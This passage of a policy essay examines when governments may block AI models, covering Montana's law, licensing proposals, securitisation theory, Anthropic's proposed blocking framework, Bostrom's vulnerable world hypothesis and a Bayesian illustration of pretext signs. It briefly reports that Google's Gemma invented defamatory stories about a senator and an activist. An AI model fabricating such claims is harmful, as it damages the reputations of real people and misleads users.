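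Montana's law lists preventing deception or harm from deepfakes as a compelling interest, so officials no longer have to prove that it is one. This weakens users' protection, because deepfakes are a convenient pretext for blocking AI models. Officials would still have to show that blocking an entire chatbot was narrowly tailored, which would usually be difficult.

The act binds only state and local government and does not change federal law, so it would not have restored Fable to anyone in Montana. It doesn't specify who may sue, how quickly a court must decide or what remedy a claimant gets. It is also unclear whether the act covers ordinary users, because it defines a government action as one that restricts a resource's "owner or invitees". Someone who uses a chatbot on a company's server would have to argue that they are an invitee.

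### Licensing that could survive in an American court

Montana's legislators wanted to make restrictions harder to justify. Mark and Scher (2025), by contrast, want the US government to require its approval before powerful models are released. In *Governing AI R&D*, they work out how such a system could satisfy the Constitution. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

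They expect courts to treat training algorithms and a chatbot's answers as protected speech, but not model weights. A licence requirement for public access would then be an administrative prior restraint, which courts sometimes allow. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that officials justify any refusal. The encryption licensing scheme that Bernstein challenged had almost none of these safeguards.

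A judge would also have to choose a level of scrutiny. Mark and Scher argue that a test for dangerous behaviour, such as helping to build a biological weapon, regulates conduct more than opinion, so it might need to pass only intermediate scrutiny. They concede that the line between conduct and opinion is blurry, because a chatbot's behaviour is mostly text, and that safety training can worsen political bias. If strict scrutiny applied, they would rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

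They add that Congress must clearly authorise the system, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies claim sweeping economic powers under vaguely worded laws. Nine months before the June order, they found that no agency had authority to restrict access to models in general. They also say a company should normally get a hearing before it loses a licence, though officials could act first in an emergency, as they may when seizing diseased food.

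Mark and Scher argue convincingly for their main point, that the Constitution permits some licensing of AI models, but their argument is weaker as protection against abuse. They say the procedural safeguards become unnecessary if a court considers the scheme content-neutral, so a licensing law could pass without these safeguards, which matter most to users.

They also want Congress to exempt the licensing agency from public consultation on its rules so that it can act quickly. White House reviews can take up to 90 days each, comment periods run from 30 to 180 days, and approval to collect information from companies can take another 208 days. AI models do change faster than that, but a published consultation gave Russian companies the chance to defeat the proposed ban on foreign models. Congress could let an urgent rule take effect immediately and expire after a few months unless the agency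 had consulted the public by then.

### A checklist for a blocking power

1. The law should define the danger. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over a specific fault, so xAI knew what to change, and both restored access within weeks. Pakistan's interior ministry claimed that defining "security" was its own business, and X stayed blocked for almost 15 months. The EU's rule on sexual deepfakes meets this standard, but "necessary and appropriate" in Article 93 is far too loose.

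2. Officials should disclose their evidence to the company and a judge at once, and to the public when it is safe. Withholding its orders helped India's government keep the Kashmir blackout in place. Evidence that would help attackers can go to outside experts under a duty of secrecy, as the EU's rules already allow.

3. Similar tools need similar treatment, so officials should test rival models for the same fault before they block one of them, or within days if the matter is urgent. In June 2026 it was left to Anthropic to publish such a comparison, after its models had gone offline.

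4. A block should expire automatically. India's emergency order against 59 Chinese apps became permanent and was still in force five years later. An expiry date is not enough if officials can simply sign another order, as they did six times in seven days in Delhi. Each renewal should require new evidence, and a judge should approve any extension beyond the first few weeks.

5. An independent judge should be able to suspend a block within days. The Calcutta High Court stopped an exam shutdown in three, while the exams were still going on. In New Caledonia, the ruling against the TikTok block came ten months after access had returned. The law should also let a court finish a case after officials withdraw the order, so that a lawsuit like Legion's does not end without a ruling.

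6. Users should have standing, meaning the right to bring a case themselves. A company whose model is blocked may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The academics who challenged Turkey's block on YouTube had standing before the European Court of Human Rights, but under the EU's AI Act people in their position would probably be turned away.

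## Does the shutdown record carry over to AI?

Governments have restricted too few AI tools for researchers to tell how often they use the dangers of AI as a pretext. The longer record of internet shutdowns and platform bans can help if officials who restrict chatbots have similar motives and face similar limits to those who ordered the earlier restrictions. Security scholars, free speech campaigners and AI developers have each given reasons to expect abuse or to doubt it.

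### Calling AI a security threat

In 1998 the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory, which explains how an ordinary political question becomes an emergency. An official declares that something precious, such as the nation, may not survive unless the state acts at once. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, calls this a securitising move. The move succeeds if an audience accepts the danger and supports measures outside the normal rules. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, for example, President François Hollande said that France was at war, and a state of emergency gave the security forces controversial new powers. Researchers can use the theory to study how leaders turned real attacks like these into grounds for exceptional measures.

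The original theory is little help in detecting a pretext because it sets motives aside. Floyd's *Security and the Environment* quotes its founders declining to "peek behind this to decide whether it is really a threat". She proposes comparing what officials said with what they then did, and asking who benefited. If their actions match the danger they described, they probably meant to protect people from it. If the actions don't match and the officials gained, for instance by keeping their budget, they probably had that gain in mind. She argues that the Clinton administrations called environmental damage a security threat but did little about it.

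Her test comes close to testing for pretext, but it can make a mistake look deliberate. The US order against Fable and Mythos was poorly matched to the danger it cited, and haste explains that mismatch at least as well as self-interest does.

The shutdown record also fits the theory less well than expected. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities outside India acknowledged only a third of protest shutdowns in 2025, and officials who say nothing are not trying to persuade an audience. Later scholars added that security measures also grow out of routine administration, without any dramatic speech. The June 2026 order looks more like routine administration. Congress had delegated export powers years earlier, so the Commerce Department could send a private letter and leave the public explanation until the next day. Officials need to persuade others mainly when they lack a power. Russia's ministry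 lacked the power to ban foreign models, and when it proposed one, companies talked the government out of it.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, argues that abstract threats meet little resistance unless people have direct experience that contradicts them. It also notes that security agencies can classify the relevant information. Most chatbot users have some direct experience. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has good reason to doubt a minister who says it corrupts everyone it talks to, but she can't tell from her letters whether the same model could hack a power station. Claims about hidden abilities are therefore easier to abuse than claims about everyday answers. In June 2026, cybersecurity specialists were the people best placed to judge such a claim, and more than 80 of them objected to the order.

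Governments may also mean different things by "safety". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which terms tended to occur within 15 words of one another in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The term most closely associated with safety was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, which makes it easy to shift from one meaning to the other. But the next closest Chinese term was "evaluation" or "testing", and word distances in policy documents are weak evidence of what officials do with a particular chatbot.

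Security language does not always lead to restrictions, either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians and companies have used rivalry with hostile states to argue for fewer rules on AI. Vice President JD Vance warned at a 2025 summit in Paris of foreign adversaries "weaponizing" AI, and Amazon told the government that open markets served national security best. An official who wants to restrict a model has to compete with colleagues who say restricting it would help China.

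### The civil-liberties case

Some free speech advocates think pressure on AI companies is already a form of censorship. In *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots*, Mchangama gives the example of Gemma, a Google model that invented defamatory stories about the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and a conservative activist. When a Google executive told a Senate hearing that such models sometimes make things up, Blackburn replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." The next day Google disabled consumer access to Gemma.

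Blackburn's complaint was fair, because nobody should have to put up with a machine that invents crimes or scandals about them. But she was also a politician with a personal stake, and no law or judge was involved. The episode supports Mchangama's claim that a company may give way to a single angry legislator. It is weaker evidence that AI safety was a pretext, since Blackburn was open about what had upset her.

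Mchangama also lists a case in which the Dutch data protection authority warned before national elections that chatbots gave biased voting advice. The timing is awkward, but everyone was free to ignore the warning.

Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, goes further in *From oversight to coercion* (2026). He argues that authoritarian governments often control technology by discrediting the protections that companies or regulators have built, rather than through direct censorship. His main example is the Trump administration, which labelled ethical safeguards "woke" and so made them politically damaging to keep. He describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. If Anthropic keeps its limits on military use and OpenAI drops its own, OpenAI gets the contract. Neither company can rely on the other to keep its limits, so both have reason to drop them, and the government keeps them in this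 position by deciding who gets the work.

Later events support part of this. A judge in California found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism, although an appeals court in Washington saw a legitimate contract dispute. Anthropic's refusal also shows that a company can resist the dilemma, though doing so has consequences. However, Gregory describes pressure to remove safeguards, while the June order, issued eight days after his article appeared, punished the company for safeguards that officials thought too weak. Within four months, one administration penalised the same company for restricting its models too much and too little. Officials may have used "security" to justify whatever they wanted at the time, but a government can also consistently want models that obey its own army and resist foreign hackers.

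Gregory seems right to conclude that giving the state more authority over AI companies doesn't necessarily protect citizens. But withholding that authority doesn't necessarily protect them either, because the officials who took Fable offline had no AI law and used an export law instead.

### The case for a power to block

Two days before that order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to aircraft, which need technical testing before they carry passengers. He would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

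These dangers are better suited to a blocking law than "manipulation" or "harmful values", because testers can check at least some of them. They can give a model and its rival the same software with a known flaw and see whether each one finds and exploits it. Such a test can justify a block, but it can also discredit one, as Anthropic's comparison of Fable with weaker models did in June. To run a similar test for traditional spiritual values, testers would first have to decide whose values count.

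Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) adds several safeguards against abuse. The agency in charge could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. It would have to sue to obtain a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could act before going to court, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Models with equivalent abilities would face the same standards, and developers could get fast judicial review.

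Under those rules, the June order would probably have failed. The framework requires evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, so a warning from Amazon, an investor, could have prompted an evaluation but not replaced one. Officials who thought a disaster was imminent could still have acted that night, but they would have had to defend the decision to a judge soon afterwards.

The proposal has weaknesses that a hostile government could exploit. Anthropic offers the safeguards as options to "mix and match", so legislators could adopt the blocking power and leave out the courts. The agency could also treat an evaluation as invalid if it considered the evaluator not qualified or independent enough, restoring some of the discretion the list of violations was meant to remove. Anthropic expects the list of risks to change over time, and critics fear that the definition of danger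 will expand. Users would have no right to challenge a block.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that rivals and critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The rules would cover Anthropic but exempt small developers, since they would apply only above a high threshold of computing power and to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. But an established company with a large testing department could comply more cheaply than a new rival of similar size.

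Rozenshtein thought the June order showed that Congress needed to set "meaningful standards and a defined process", and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* made the same diagnosis in its title. A lawful power could make improvised orders less tempting by giving officials a proper procedure for real emergencies, but it would not stop officials who find the procedure inconvenient. The Pentagon skipped several of the detailed safeguards in an existing law when it labelled Anthropic a risk. Congress would also need to bar the use of export letters to get around the new law.

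In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes a more general case for acting early. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be far too many. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

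If it does, he argues, states would need an extraordinary ability to stop individuals, including by mass surveillance, and might need it within hours of a discovery. They could not build such a system that quickly, so they would have to prepare it beforehand.

Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could help despots survive rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He describes a surveillance system kept on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism" and says creating one is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the danger by preventing a worse one begun in a panic.

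The economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

Bostrom's argument only supports suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as mass murder, so it doesn't justify blocking a chatbot over election posters or exam answers. But his point about timing applies well to AI, since officials improvised badly in June 2026. A blocking law with court review is also far less intrusive than the surveillance he describes.

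His thought experiment also shows why pretexts can be hard to detect. If glass and a battery could make a bomb, a government would have to close physics departments without being able to explain why. The ban would be sincere, but the public would see a sudden, sweeping restriction imposed for secret reasons. Honest restrictions can therefore be harder to distinguish from dishonest ones when the danger is greater.

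### Why a censor might not need AI risk

A repressive government may have little use for any of these arguments, because it already has enough pretexts. Access Now (2026) reports that authorities in Eastern Europe and Central Asia shut down the internet 29 times in 2025, often citing national security, and that Russia's shutdowns were tied to alleged drone threats. Ukraine does attack Russia with drones, so this reason is both convenient and hard to refute. A governor who can cite drones doesn't need to explain the risks of AI. Most restrictions on AI tools so far have also rested on older grounds, which fits this view.

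A censor may also prefer to use AI rather than block it. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* summarises research by ASPI, an Australian think tank, which found that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship. The state also supports models for languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor what people say in those languages. A government that plans to use AI this way has good reason to keep its domestic AI industry running.

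But the sceptical view applies best to countries where officials hardly have to justify themselves. When a minister must persuade a parliament, a judge or a foreign company, saying that a model helps hackers is much more useful than saying that it insulted the minister. AI-risk framing may therefore help officials least in the countries with the most shutdowns, and most where courts and legislatures still demand a respectable reason. Independent courts in those countries are also more likely to expose a pretext, as happened to the Pentagon.

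### What carries over from shutdowns

The conditions that make shutdowns easy to misuse are mostly present in AI policy too. Pakistan's interior ministry cited "national security" as a reason to block X, and the US Commerce Department's phrase "unacceptable risk" is hardly more precise. India's government withheld its Kashmir orders from the people challenging them, and American officials never published their technical evidence against Fable. In both settings officials can say there is no time to explain. They may have a better excuse when the warning is about AI, since a working attack can spread within hours and describing it may help the next attacker.

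It can also take less effort to cut people off from AI. To shut down a country's internet, a ministry normally has to instruct every large telecom company. One letter to Anthropic took Fable offline worldwide in an evening. Only a government with power over the developer can do this, which gives the United States unusual reach. Other governments still have to block foreign chatbots at the network level, much as they block websites.

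Downloadable models weaken the comparison between internet shutdowns and AI restrictions. After Google disabled consumer access to Gemma, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it, and neither Google nor Blackburn could take those copies back. A protester whose mobile network is down has no similar backup. However, most people don't run their own models, and the most capable ones are usually available only through their developers' servers, so downloads protect a determined programmer better than someone who relies on an app. Downloads may also push governments to intervene before release, when no copies exist and the public hasn't started using the model. The US government's limits on GPT-5.6 caused much less outcry than the loss of Fable, probably for that reason.

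Businesses' dependence on AI also restrains governments, but perhaps not by much. Businesses depend on the internet too, yet governments still shut it down hundreds of times a year, usually briefly or locally enough for the damage to be bearable. The Russian companies that objected to a ban on foreign models faced a permanent, nationwide loss. A government that blocked chatbots for one weekend, or only for private users, might hear few complaints from business.

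Shutdowns and AI restrictions differ most in what they achieve. A shutdown stops people from talking to one another, which helps a government facing a march that afternoon. A chatbot can write a flyer for the march, but it can't tell the crowd which street the police have closed, so blocking it gives the government little immediate help. If this is right, election and protest dates should predict AI restrictions less well than they predict shutdowns. ChatGPT's brief failure in Russia shortly before the September 2026 elections may be an exception, though nobody has established who or what caused it.

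AI orders have also tended to target companies rather than populations. A researcher studying a shutdown would look for a protest or an election, but an order against a developer may follow a failed contract negotiation or an embarrassing interview. Someone who checked only for protests and elections would have missed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Users may lose access in such a dispute even though officials have given them little thought.

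The shutdown record is a fairly good guide to how officials behave when they have vague powers and can withhold evidence. It doesn't help much in predicting when they will restrict AI tools, and its totals can't be turned into a forecast.

### How much should one warning sign count?

Bayes' rule combines a general record with the facts of one case. It starts with a prior, the probability that a measure is a pretext before considering its details, and adjusts it according to how much more often a warning sign occurs in pretexts than in sincere measures. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. For simplicity, every restriction is either a pretext or sincere, and overreactions count as sincere.

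Suppose that 30% of restrictions are pretexts. Officials withhold their evidence in 60% of pretexts and in 20% of sincere measures. Among 1,000 restrictions there are then 300 pretexts, of which 180 show the sign, and 700 sincere measures, of which 140 show it. If officials have withheld their evidence, the probability of a pretext is 180 out of 320, or about 56%:

0.30 × 0.60 ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.56

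If officials don't publish their evidence, the probability that a measure is a pretext nearly doubles, but 44% of these measures are still sincere. If officials do publish it, the probability falls to 120 out of 680, or about 18%.

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 10%, the same sign raises the probability only to 25%. The shutdown record matters because it can inform the prior, but a bad analogy also does the most harm at this step. Someone who takes the prior from Russian platform bans will suspect almost any order from a Swedish ministry.

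How much withheld evidence tells us also depends on how often honest officials withhold it. If the danger is a method of attack that they can't safely describe, they might withhold evidence in half of all sincere cases instead of a fifth. Withholding would then raise the probability of pretext from 30% to only 34%. Bostrom's secret physics ban is an extreme example. Refusing to show the evidence even to a judge in private would be more informative, because an honest government has much less reason to do that.

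A second sign, such as a vague legal basis, may add little evidence of pretext, because the same habit of secrecy can produce both it and withheld evidence. Suppose a vague legal basis occurs in 60% of pretexts and 20% of sincere measures. If the two signs were independent within each group, 108 pretexts and 28 sincere measures would show both, and the probability of pretext would reach 79%. Suppose instead that, among restrictions with withheld evidence, 80% of the pretexts and 60% of the sincere measures also have a vague legal basis. Then 144 pretexts and 84 sincere measures would show both, and the probability would be 63%.

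| Illustrative case | Pretexts | Sincere measures | Probability of pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| All restrictions | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Evidence withheld | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Both signs, if independent | 108 | 28 | 79% |
| Both signs, if related | 144 | 84 | 63% |

The second sign now adds seven percentage points instead of 23, and it would add nothing if it always accompanied the first. The error from treating signs as independent grows quickly as more are added. Multiplying all six this way would give a probability above 99%, even if one rushed decision had produced most of them.

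Haste probably led to the excessive breadth, unequal treatment and neglect of milder options in June 2026. Officials who gave Anthropic 90 minutes had no time to design a narrower order, test rival models or wait for a repair. These three problems may therefore largely amount to one ground for suspicion.
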